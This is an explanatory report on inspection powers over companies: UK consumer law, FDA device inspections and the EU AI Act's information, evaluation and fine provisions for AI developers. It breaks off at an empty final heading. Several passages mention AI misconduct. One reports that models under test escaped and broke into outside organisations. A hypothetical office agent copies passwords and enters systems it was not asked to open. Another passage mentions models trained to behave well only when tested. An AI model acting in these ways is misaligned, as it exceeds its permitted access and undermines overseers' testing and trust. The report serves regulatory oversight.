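# Regulators' powers to inspect quality systems, logs and premises, and their use on AI developers

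## What regulators can demand: records, logs, access and entry

Inspection powers give public officials the legal right to obtain evidence from inside a company, including its internal records, data, products and, if necessary, the contents of its buildings. In an inspection, officials examine a company's records, staff and facilities, either on site or remotely. Regulators of drugs, aircraft, banks and nuclear plants have held such powers for decades. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has held some of them over developers of foundation models, the large, multipurpose AI models that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

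### Quality systems and why regulators read them

Much of what an inspector reads comes from the company's quality-management system, the written procedures, responsibilities and records it uses to control how it designs, tests, releases and corrects its products. The most widely used template is ISO 9001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO (2015) reports more than a million certificates in 189 countries. The 2026 edition keeps the same core framework, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

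A factory that presses tablets has written procedures that set out which raw materials buyers may accept, how often technicians calibrate each machine and who must sign before a batch leaves. If a press drifts overnight and makes tablets that are slightly too light, the machine's log (a record a system makes automatically as it runs) shows when the weight began to fall. A deviation report shows who noticed, what they did with the affected tablets and whether anyone found the cause. The training files show whether the night operator had been trained in the procedure. An inspector can use these records to tell whether the factory catches its errors or has just been lucky so far.

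Testing a sample of tablets cannot show that the whole batch is sound. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a manufacturer that tests only 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, because the test destroys them. If one tablet in a hundred were faulty, or 20,000 in all, a random sample of 100 would still miss every faulty one about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). US law therefore treats a drug made in violation of the manufacturing rules as "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

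Records are limited as evidence because the company writes them. Staff can ignore an excellent procedure, and a regulator who read only the records would learn mainly how the company describes itself. So regulators usually want to examine both the records and the product, and sometimes to visit the premises where staff do the work.

### The ladder of powers

Powers to obtain evidence escalate in a fairly similar order across legal systems, from a written request to forced entry. In British consumer law, Schedule 5 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* contains nearly all of them. Trading standards officers, the local officials who police shops and traders, use them on businesses from bakeries to car dealers.

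A regulator's mildest option is a voluntary request. An official can ask a question without a legal trigger, and a company that declines to answer breaks no law, though it may well receive a firmer request. Until August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises foundation models, could engage with developers informally but could not compel them (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

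A binding information request obliges the recipient to answer. Under the British scheme, the officer serves a written notice that states its purpose, and may specify the form of the answer. The officer can also require the recipient to create a document, such as a spreadsheet that compiles scattered figures, according to Business Companion's *Investigatory Powers of Consumer Law Enforcers* (2015), a guide for traders. In one of the guide's examples, an online seller's customers complain that they were not told of their 14-day right to cancel, and the officer demands the script used by call-center staff. Trading standards officers must reasonably suspect a breach before they serve such a notice. If the trader does not comply, the officer can ask a court to order compliance.

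Officers cannot demand legally privileged material from the trader, and prosecutors cannot use the answers in a criminal case against the person who gave them, except for offenses such as perjury or obstruction. This protection is limited, because officers may collect the same information again on the premises, and prosecutors may use that. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for failing to answer, without going to court first.

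An order to preserve data doesn't require a company to hand anything over, but it can cover everything the company holds on a subject. The Commission used one on 8 January 2026 against X, Elon Musk's social network, after sexualized images of women and children had spread there. X had to keep all internal documents and data on Grok, its built-in chatbot, until the end of the year. The Commission acted on doubts about X's compliance rather than a finding against it. A spokesman quoted in GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* paraphrased the order as "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them", because officials might ask for them later. The Commission did not open a new formal investigation until 26 January, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). A platform that deletes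 material despite such an order risks a fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Preservation matters most for logs, because companies commonly erase them on a schedule.

Regulators can start testing a product by buying it. A trading standards officer may buy a bottle of vodka from a shop to check whether it is counterfeit. The officer doesn't need to give notice, get a warrant or suspect wrongdoing, and the shopkeeper is unlikely to refuse the sale because the officer looks like any other customer. An official can open a chatbot account in the same way, but the account only gives access to the finished product with its filters on. To examine the underlying model, a regulator needs the developer's help.

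EU law therefore contains a separate power of model evaluation, which lets the European Commission test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can use this power where a developer's documents leave questions open, or where its scientific panel sends a formal alert about serious risks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include source code, the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would track the testers. A developer that refuses access faces a fine.

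British officers may enter a business, though not a home, at any reasonable time without a warrant, but they may not force their way in. For a routine inspection, the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* requires them to give the occupier at least two working days' written notice, explaining why entry is necessary and describing the offense of obstruction. They can skip the notice if they reasonably suspect a breach, if a warning would defeat the purpose of the visit, or if there is an imminent risk to safety. Once inside, they may inspect goods, test equipment, require documents and, where they suspect a breach, seize evidence. A trader who obstructs them risks prosecution.

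Trading standards officers generally need reasonable suspicion before they can require a trader to produce documents to check compliance, but not for documents that the law obliges the trader to keep. If a law for AI companies followed this model, requiring a company to keep a record would also open that record to routine inspection. Inspectors would still generally need reasonable suspicion to demand records that the company keeps for its own purposes.

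Officers need a search warrant from a court to force entry. The usual grounds are that the trader has refused entry, or that someone would probably hide or destroy the evidence if given notice. In Business Companion's example, officers with a warrant force their way into the premises of a trader in counterfeit DVDs, break open containers and take the discs and invoices. The term "container" includes electronic devices.

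Prosecutors may have search powers of their own, and some have already used them on a company with an AI product. On 3 February 2026, French prosecutors searched X's offices in France as part of a criminal investigation, not a safety inspection. *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (Corbet, 2026) reports that their cybercrime unit opened the case a year earlier, after a lawmaker alleged that biased algorithms were distorting the platform. The unit widened the case when Grok produced Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes.

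Officials need not start with their weakest power and work up. An officer who suspects a petrol station of giving short measure can buy some fuel and, if the amount falls short, enter without notice and test the pumps. An officer investigating counterfeit DVDs may go straight to the court.

### Inspection, investigation, supervision and audit

A regulator can visit a business for a routine inspection or as part of an investigation. A routine inspection needs no suspicion, and the business may have been picked from a list. Bromley Council, a London local authority, mentions an annual program of inspections, alongside visits that officers make because of complaints or a trader's history. An investigation starts from a suspected breach, which gives officials stronger powers, such as entry without notice and seizure. Requiring suspicion protects companies from speculative searches, but it also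 means that investigators tend to arrive after somebody has complained or something has gone wrong, whereas a routine inspector may find a fault that nobody suspected.

Supervision is continuous oversight by officials with standing access to a company's information and wide discretion over what to do with it. It developed in banking. Bank supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview employees at all levels, evaluate new products before launch and require changes when a pattern worries them, as Wills describes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* ("frontier" meaning the most advanced). They do this outside normal investigations, without waiting for a suspected breach. Because supervisors have such wide discretion, a company may not know in advance what will satisfy them, and they may grow deferential towards an industry that pays much better than the government does.

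A private audit rests on a contract. A company can hire an independent certification body to certify it to ISO 9001 (ISO does not issue certificates), or it can invite its customers to audit its quality system. ISO stresses that certification is voluntary, although buyers commonly ask for it, including in government tenders, so companies can face real commercial pressure to get it. The auditors may be as skilled as government inspectors, but they see only what the contract entitles them to see. A company that shuts them out loses a certificate or a customer. It does not face a fine or an officer returning with a warrant.

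### Foundation models and the companies behind them

Developers of foundation models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral AI. EU law calls them "providers" and their products "general-purpose AI models".

An AI model is one part of the product that people use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that many of them blur the terms "model" and "system". It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture, the design that connects them. A system is the model plus further components, including an interface through which inputs and outputs pass. ChatGPT is a system, and an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks by taking its own actions, usually is too. The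 European Commission reasons that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and have some form of interface, so the rules for models and for systems both apply to it.

The boundary between a service and its underlying model matters because a regulator may have power over only one of them. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the ban applied to the service, while the data may already have been embedded in the model, where the remedy could not reach it.

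The case for reading a manufacturer's records is, if anything, stronger for AI developers than for the tablet factory. Users can put an unlimited variety of requests to a foundation model, so any set of tests is a tiny sample. Unlike a tablet, which harms nobody until somebody swallows it, a model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it. In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and broke into outside organizations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The evidence was in the logs of the test runs and whatever staff had written down about how they set them up, so a test purchase would not have revealed it. Wills makes the related point that a developer may know of a jump in its models' abilities well before it tells the public, and may already be using those models in its own work.

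As of December 2026, the European Union can compel developers to provide evidence and has begun to ask for it. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and is assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open this month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, so it is uncertain whether the law covers what happened, and lawyers were already disputing its reach when Constantin (2026) wrote *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The United States relies mainly on general law, such as consumer protection, rather than on inspection powers written for AI. Whether governments should go further is disputed. Wills would forbid companies to train models above a certain amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision, but concedes that the regime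 might gradually widen and that supervisors who hold developers' secrets would become a target for hackers.

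## How the FDA inspects a manufacturer's quality system

People who want stronger inspection powers over AI developers often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects the makers of drugs and medical devices. Its device inspections are the closer parallel, because many devices run on software and their makers keep changing them after launch. On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced both its quality rules for devices and its method for inspecting compliance, so older descriptions of device inspections are partly out of date.

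Suppose a company makes an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The FDA inspected the company some years ago and found no serious problems. The company has since sent hospitals a software update and is now due for another inspection.

### The power to enter and to read records

The FDA's authority to inspect comes from section 704 of the main American law on drugs and devices, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 374). An investigator who shows credentials and gives written notice to the owner, operator or agent in charge may enter the factory at any reasonable time. The FDA doesn't have to suspect a violation. One notice covers the whole inspection, even if it takes several days, but the inspection has to start and finish with reasonable promptness.

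Congress expanded this power in stages. Under the original act of 1938, inspectors needed the owner's permission, until Congress dropped that condition in 1953, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Inspection*. For many products, an inspection still covers mainly physical things, such as equipment, materials, containers and labels. In 1962 Congress let inspectors of prescription drug makers examine everything on the site that bears on a violation, including records, files, processes and controls. It extended this broader power in 1976 to "restricted devices", which companies may sell only under conditions such as a doctor's order, and in 1997 to over-the-counter drugs. In December 2022 it deleted the word "restricted", so the broader power now covers all devices.

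The investigator still may not demand financial data, pricing data, or sales data other than shipment records. Nor may the investigator demand personnel data, except for the qualifications of technical and professional staff, or research data, except for data on drugs and devices that other rules already open to the FDA. At the pump company, the investigator can ask whether the engineer who approved the software update had the right training, but not what she earns. If the company rushed the update out to meet a sales target, the investigator probably can't demand to see the target.

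The FDA's manual for investigators, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026, compliance program 7382.850), also limits when they may read design and development records. They may do so only once the company has made the device or has done something that shows the product is meant to be a device, such as asking an ethics board to approve a clinical study or filing an application with the FDA. A change to a device already on the market also counts, so investigators can read the file on the pump's software update, but they might not be able to read the plans for an entirely new pump. A similar rule would work poorly for AI developers, because the break-ins of summer 2026 happened while the models were still being tested.

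The FDA can also get records without a visit. Congress extended this power from drugs to devices in 2022. On request, a company must send any records an investigator could have read on site, on paper or electronically, at its own expense and within a reasonable time. The FDA must describe the records and explain why it wants them before or instead of an inspection. It may then use them to meet some or all of the requirements of a routine inspection. Sending records doesn't exempt a company from a visit, and the investigator may ask for the same documents again on arrival.

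The 2022 amendments also let the FDA enter the sites where people ran or analyzed studies supporting a marketing application. Whoever operates the site must give the FDA access to any electronic system that holds or processes the study records. This is the most explicit right in section 704 to access a company's computer system, rather than receive copies of what is on it.

### Choosing the company and preparing the visit

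US law requires the FDA to schedule device inspections by risk. The FDA gives top priority to inspections it needs before it can decide on an approval, follow-ups to earlier violations and visits prompted by a specific warning sign. Its next priority is previously uninspected makers of the highest-risk class of device, along with makers of implants, life-support equipment and devices with many recalls. It doesn't routinely inspect makers of the lowest-risk class.

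A company can avoid routine FDA inspections by joining the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which a recognized private auditor carries out one audit for several countries' regulators. The FDA reads the auditor's report and classifies the result itself. It can still send its own investigators if something goes wrong.

The pump company has not joined, so it gets a call. Unless the visit is "for cause", meaning that specific information prompted it, the FDA has to announce a device inspection within a reasonable time beforehand. It says what type of inspection is coming and roughly how long it will take, and where feasible it names some of the records it will want. (The case for unannounced visits belongs with the evidence on what visits achieve.)

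Before the inspection, the investigator checks the FDA's records on the pump. These include the reports manufacturers must file on deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and on malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. The records also include complaints from users and reports of earlier repairs and recalls. Suppose the investigator finds several reports of pumps delivering too much of a drug, all from after the software update.

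The FDA bases the size of an inspection team on the product's complexity and past problems, and it can add technical specialists from its device center. If a large manufacturer handles complaints at one site and design at another, the investigator's supervisor asks colleagues whether someone should also inspect the second site.

### What the investigator checks

A medical device manufacturer has to meet the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation. The agency issued it as *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) and gave manufacturers two years to prepare. The regulation is meant to bring American rules closer to those of other countries, mainly by adopting ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. ISO 13485 covers much the same ground as ISO 9001, but companies that sell devices in the United States now have to follow it by law. The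 regulation incorporates the 2016 edition by reference, which gives that text the same force as if the FDA had written it into the regulation.

The first version of these rules, in 1978, covered manufacturing, packing, storage and installation, so a factory could follow them and still make badly designed devices. In 1990 Congress let the FDA regulate design too, after findings that faulty design caused a significant proportion of recalls.

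Under the previous inspection method, investigators concentrated on four parts of the quality system. The new manual divides the system into six areas, and FDA Law Blog's *Another QMSR Town Hall* (2026) reports that every inspection now includes all six. Each area contains "elements", such as complaint handling or software validation, and each element corresponds to particular clauses of the standard or the regulation.

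| Area | What the investigator wants to know | Elements listed | Compulsory in the fuller inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change control | Whether the company weighs the risk of a change before making it | 4 | 1 |
| Design and development | Whether the design work leads to a safe device that does its job | 12 | 7 |
| Management oversight | Whether top managers provide the resources and use risk in their decisions | 14 | 3 |
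| Measurement, analysis and improvement | Whether the company finds its own problems and reduces them | 10 | 7 |
| Outsourcing and purchasing | Whether it controls its suppliers and contractors | 3 | 1 |
| Production and service provision | Whether it plans, monitors and controls how it makes and services the device | 11 | 3, or 4 for sterile devices |

Investigators check four other requirements where they apply. The company must report deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and also any repairs and recalls it makes to reduce a risk to health. It must be able to trace each unit of some devices, such as certain implants, to the patient. It must also give its devices a unique identifier so that a hospital can tell which version it has.

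The investigator follows one of two inspection models, which determine how much the inspection covers. Under Model 1, the investigator picks at least one element from each of six areas, out of 54 elements in total. This model is used for companies that did acceptably in their last inspection, and for follow-up and for-cause inspections, where the assignment usually specifies the risk to investigate. Model 2 has a fixed list of at least 22 elements. Investigators use it for companies with no inspection history and before the FDA approves a device in the highest-risk class. Under either model, the investigator can add elements if something looks wrong.

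The pump company gets Model 1, so the choice of elements matters a great deal. That choice is guided by the company's risk file, which sets out how the pump could hurt somebody and what the company does to prevent it. FDA panelists said at the town hall that investigators will review these files, the analysis of hazards and harms, and the documents that show how the company put its controls into practice. Investigators asked for risk documents in the past too, but they now put much more weight on them.

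Suppose the pump's risk file lists over-delivery as a hazard and an alarm as the control. Under change control, the investigator would probably choose "product and process changes" and ask for the records of the update, to see whether anyone had assessed its effect on the alarm before release. Under measurement, analysis and improvement, the investigator would naturally choose complaint handling. They could read the complaints about over-delivery, check that the company reported the serious ones to the FDA, and look for signs that anyone reopened the risk file as a result. If a contractor wrote the update, the investigator could also examine outsourcing. An investigator who follows one hazard this way can cover most of the quality system, and normally reads several records of each kind before deciding that a control works.

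Because the company's own list of hazards guides the inspection, a company that has overlooked or played down a hazard may steer the investigator away from it. Investigators can partly guard against this by first reading reports and complaints from hospitals and patients as well as the manufacturer, and by walking through the plant. The manual also treats underestimated or outdated risk information as a possible serious violation in itself. Still, a lot depends on the individual investigator. *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (Mullen and Baumhardt, 2026), by a lawyer and a regulatory expert who advise manufacturers, points out that the FDA doesn't spell out how investigators should use the risks to judge compliance, beyond asking them to think critically.

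Investigators may cite the company for poor design procedures or for failing to follow good ones, but not because they think the design itself is unsafe or ineffective. If a high-risk device is under approval, they pass such doubts to the FDA's reviewers, who assess the product separately. Investigators don't routinely take samples, because the FDA generally doesn't need them to support a warning letter about a quality system. An inspection can therefore show that nobody tested the pump's alarm after the update, but somebody else has to establish whether the alarm works.

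### Reading the company's own criticism

The biggest change in 2026 concerns three kinds of document that the FDA had long left unread: reports of internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. In an internal audit, a company checks whether its own staff follow its procedures. In a supplier audit, it checks the firms that sell it parts or services. In a management review, senior managers review the results and decide what to change. If anyone at the pump company has written down that engineers keep skipping the risk assessment for small software updates, it's probably in one of these documents.

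The old regulation exempted all three from inspection. The usual explanation is that the agency wanted companies to criticize themselves without worrying that it would cite them for what they wrote. Global Key Solutions' *QMSR Changes and What to Expect*, on a compliance vendor's website, repeats this explanation. An older policy guide on access to audit results, FDA (2007), now carries a notice saying that it predates the new rule and does not bind the agency or the public.

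Manufacturers tried to keep the exemption. Most of the numerous comments the FDA received on it while drafting the rule asked the agency to leave it in place, according to a passage of the final rule that LeBlanc (2024), in *FDA inspections*, posted to a professional forum. The agency declined, and in its *Quality Management System Regulation Frequently Asked Questions* it reasons that manufacturers already have to provide these documents to other regulators, so making them available to FDA investigators is no additional burden. This reasoning doesn't address how FDA access might affect what people write in the documents.

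An FDA official quoted by The FDA Group, a consultancy, confirmed that investigators can also look at records from before 2 February 2026, including those the old rule protected, such as audits. A quality manager who wrote a blunt audit in 2024, confident that the FDA would never see it, may now have to hand it over.

It is less clear how often investigators will ask for these files. Keisha Thomas, an FDA official who works on device compliance, told a conference on 6 May 2026 that the agency needs a reason to open them, such as violations in risk management (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*). The inspection manual contains no such condition. Under Model 2, investigators must cover both internal audits and management review. They could perhaps do so by checking that the audits took place on schedule, without reading the findings, but the manual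 does not limit them to that. Thomas's remark fits Model 1 better, and it describes current practice, which the agency could change without a new rule.

Companies may write less in their internal audits, or write more vaguely, if they know the FDA might read them. At the same conference, Jennifer Newberger, a lawyer who moderated the panel, called access to internal audits a "huge change" and asked whether companies would become less open in their own records. Philip Desjardins, another lawyer, said that nobody had yet raised the problem with him and that it was too early to tell. Jaimi Gaffe of Johnson & Johnson said that her company had been training staff on the change and was being "more careful" about the language in its audits, so that they present the context accurately. This care could make it easier to tell serious failings from trivial ones, but it could also mean that lawyers now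 review the drafts.

Mullen and Baumhardt share the concern about detail and openness, but they also give the main reply, that auditors who certify companies to ISO 13485 have been reading these documents for years. If outside readers made honest auditing impossible, they should already have done so at every certified company.

A certifier can usually do no worse than withhold a certificate, while the FDA can go to court. Some American manufacturers may also never have been visited by an ISO 13485 auditor. But a bland audit carries risks too. If the pump company's audit found nothing wrong with its software changes and the investigator finds many problems, the company has shown that it can't detect its own failures, which the audit was meant to do. And because older audits are now open to inspection, an investigator can compare audits from before and after February 2026 and see whether the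 later ones are less critical. Nobody has yet published such a comparison.

### The first months

Thomas told the conference that the FDA had carried out "just north of 100" inspections under the new regulation by early May 2026. Between February and mid-April, investigators' written observations most often concerned risk management, followed by outsourcing and then complaint handling. Problems with device identifiers and corrective actions were also frequent.

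These results are limited evidence. Eglovitch's report gives a ranking without numbers, so it doesn't show how many companies had trouble with risk management. Investigators also tend to find what they look for, and the FDA had just told them to focus every inspection on risk. Still, the ranking suggests that some manufacturers had not caught up with what the agency now expects, despite two years' notice and a published manual.

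### Form 483 and the company's reply

Before leaving, the investigator gives the company a list of observations on Form 483. Section 704 requires a written report only on signs of filth, decomposition or insanitary conditions, but the FDA also uses the form for quality-system violations. The most serious observations come first. At the pump company, the first might be that staff released a software update without assessing its effect on the risk of over-delivery. The form includes a notice that the list is not exhaustive and that the company remains responsible for auditing itself and correcting any other problems.

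A Form 483 records what the investigator observed, before the FDA has decided what to do about it. The company can dispute an observation or describe its corrections during the inspection or afterwards, according to the form's wording in *Medical Device Premarket Approval and Postmarket Inspections*, an earlier set of FDA instructions. The company should reply in writing within 15 business days. A quick and thorough reply counts in its favor but doesn't rule out further action. For major or urgent problems, the company can ask for nonbinding feedback on a proposed correction, which the FDA must give within 45 days.

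The FDA then puts the inspection into one of three classes:

- **No Action Indicated:** the investigator found nothing objectionable, or nothing that justifies going further.
- **Voluntary Action Indicated:** there were problems, but they fall short of the threshold for regulatory action.
- **Official Action Indicated:** the FDA's staff recommend regulatory action.

The investigators' office proposes the most serious class, and the device center reviews the company's history, its reply and any other data on the device before deciding what to do. *FDA's Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (Masley-Joseph, 2026) gives examples of findings that may lead to action, including a failure to feed complaints and other experience from the market back into risk management. If the pump company knew of the over-delivery reports and never reopened its risk file, that would be such a failure. If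 it had done the assessment properly but filed it in the wrong place, it would probably receive the middle classification.

The FDA's main tool for serious violations is a warning letter, which sets out the violations and asks for prompt correction. The next inspection should be a follow-up to check whether the company has done what it promised. The agency can also order a recall or detain devices temporarily, and it can ask a court to seize devices, halt production by injunction or punish individuals. It can fine a company for breaking the quality regulation only if the departure was significant or knowing, or if it put public health at risk. Before approval, the agency can simply withhold permission to sell the device until the company fixes the problems.

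The FDA has a special letter for companies that correct violations after a warning letter, pass the next inspection and then violate the rules again. It asks the company to hire an outside expert to audit the whole quality system and certify the result every year, for up to two years. The chief executive must also certify having personally received and reviewed the expert's report, and that the company has made the corrections it calls for. If the certificates turn out to be false, the case can go to criminal investigators.

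### Refusing an inspection

If a drug maker delays, denies or limits an FDA inspection, or refuses entry, the law treats the drugs from that site as adulterated. The same now holds for devices under an August 2017 law, according to the FDA manual. In June 2024, the agency published its final guidance on what counts as delay or refusal.

If the pump company turned the investigator away, it could no longer legally sell the pumps it makes at that site. As with a breach of the manufacturing rules, this applies even if nothing is wrong with the pumps. A fixed fine would deter refusal much less, because a rich company might prefer to pay it if the records were embarrassing enough.

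The rule also has practical force abroad, where American officials have no power to enter premises. If a foreign manufacturer or its government refuses an inspection, the FDA can put the company on an import alert, and border officials may then detain its devices without examining them.

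## The European Commission's powers over AI developers

Most of the leading AI developers have their main sites in the United States, where EU officials have no right of entry, so the European Commission has the same difficulty with them that the FDA has with foreign factories. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models still bind any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act.

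A hypothetical Californian developer sells an AI agent for office work, which runs on the developer's own model. Several European customers complain that the agent has copied passwords from shared files and used them to get into systems nobody had asked it to open. An official in the AI Office wants to know whether the developer saw this behavior in its own tests and, if so, why it released the agent. The official's powers over the model differ from those over the agent.

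### Model or system

Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act cover models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use them to demand information, test a model, require changes and impose fines. Article 75a, added by a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus, covers certain AI systems. It gives the Commission powers more like those of a trading standards officer, including entry to premises.

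Article 75(1) defines two groups of systems that the AI Office supervises, which Christoph described in May 2026, when lawmakers were still negotiating the amendment. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company that developed the model, such as ChatGPT or the office agent. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform, such as Grok on X. A customer-service chatbot that a bank builds on a model licensed from OpenAI falls into neither group, and a national authority would normally supervise it.

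| What the official needs | Model | System under Article 75a |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and answers | Information request (Article 91) | Voluntary request or binding decision |
| A test | Evaluation, with access up to the weights (Article 92) | Order to give access to the system and explain it |
| Preservation of records | No express power | Order to retain data and documents |
| Answers from staff in person | No express power | Questions during an inspection |
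| Entry to premises | No express power | Yes, within the EU |
| Changes to the product, or its withdrawal | Measures (Article 93) | Powers of a national market surveillance authority |

The agent may misuse passwords because the model learned to do so in training, or because the product gives it access to too many files. The official can't know at the start which is the cause, so it makes sense to use both sets of powers. A retention order should come early to preserve the agent's logs.

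### Requesting information about a model

Officials will usually begin with a request for information under Article 91, because much of what comes later depends on the answers. Under the official text of *Article 91*, the Commission may ask for the documentation the Act requires a developer to draw up, and for any further information it needs to assess compliance, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. Article 53 generally requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. The Act exempts those who release a model under a free and open-source license, unless the model poses "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it is among the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk.

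A request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the developer must provide and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. An official would do better to ask for specific records than to ask how the developer tests its agents for safety, which may produce only a polished summary. For example, the official could ask for every test in the six months before release in which the model used a password it had not been given, the settings of those tests, and the record of who approved the release. Even a reply that no such tests exist would be useful, because the developer can be fined if it is false.

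The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it sends a request, where officials can find out what records exist and what the company calls them. The scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own work.

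If the developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### Testing the model

The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, according to *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The words "in particular" suggest that the AI Office can act without an alert. Before either step, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

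Suppose the office agent's developer sends 400 pages of test results, but all the tests used the finished product with its filters on. The official still can't tell whether the underlying model tends to misuse passwords, which is a good reason for an evaluation.

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out how an evaluation works. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission first adopts a decision that lists the tools and components it wants and sets a deadline. It can also specify minimum speeds and volumes, so that a developer can't provide access that is too slow or limited to be useful. For example, if the testers had 10,000 tasks to run and the developer allowed them 100 a day, the evaluation would take more than three months.

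Access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. For the password problem, an ordinary programming interface might be enough if the developer turned the filters off. Testers might need the weights to find out whether someone had trained the model to behave well only when it appears to be under test. They can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system during a session, such as by altering an agent's instructions halfway through a task. Because the Commission may ask for every level of access that employees have, a developer whose researchers use a version of the model without its usual refusals may have to provide that version.

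The Commission can have logging switched off during an evaluation because a developer that could read the test questions could train the model to answer them well, and later results would then mean little. But developers normally log access to their models' weights to protect them from theft, so the Commission may have logging disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Testers using a programming interface could perhaps ask the developer to stop recording their questions but keep recording which accounts connect.

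The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can publish a call for applicants and draw up a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use ordinary procurement. When it judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, but a recent contract doesn't automatically exclude anyone. A strict ban would be hard to apply. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models, and some of them will have learned how by working with developers.

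The developer may object to an expert in writing. The Commission can end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. It can also dismiss an expert whose circumstances change or whose security measures become inadequate.

### Requiring changes

Suppose the evaluation shows that the model often uses passwords it finds, even after users tell it not to. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may require the developer to meet its obligations under the Act. If the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission may require the developer to reduce that risk. It may also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

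The official may prefer to negotiate. In a structured dialogue, the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments, such as retraining the model and having outsiders test it again before the next release. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct, without a finding that they broke the law. Settling is quicker than litigation, and the developer knows better than the official which fixes will work. A promise to "strengthen safeguards" would be hard to enforce, so the official should insist on commitments an outsider can check, such as a maximum rate of password misuse on an agreed test.

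If the developer breaks its commitments, or if the decision to close the case rested on misleading information, the Commission can reopen proceedings.

The implementing regulation also provides for interim measures in urgent cases. Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs to find only that the developer appears, on first examination, to have broken the Act. Articles 91 to 93 do not include this power, so a developer might well argue in court that the Commission cannot give it to itself in procedural rules.

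### Fines and the steps before them

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, it equals 7.5 percent of turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

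The same ceiling applies whether the developer breaks the rules on models, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a required measure. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such reduction. The lower figures match Article 99(5), which covers misleading information about AI systems. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €600 million for giving the official a false answer about its model, and up to €200 million for a false answer about its agent.

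Setting the same maximum fine for withholding documents as for other violations removes an incentive to withhold them. If the fine for withholding documents were at most a third of the fine for the violation they would reveal, a company with damaging test results might prefer to pay it.

The Commission can request information and evaluate a model before it opens formal proceedings, so outsiders can infer little from the absence of proceedings about how far officials have got. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can ask for an extension. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, reported that the draft rules had guaranteed only 14 days.

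The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or after the conduct ends if it is ongoing. The five years restart each time the Commission requests information or model access, invites the developer to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings, up to a total of ten years. The period pauses while a case is in court.

### Inspecting a system

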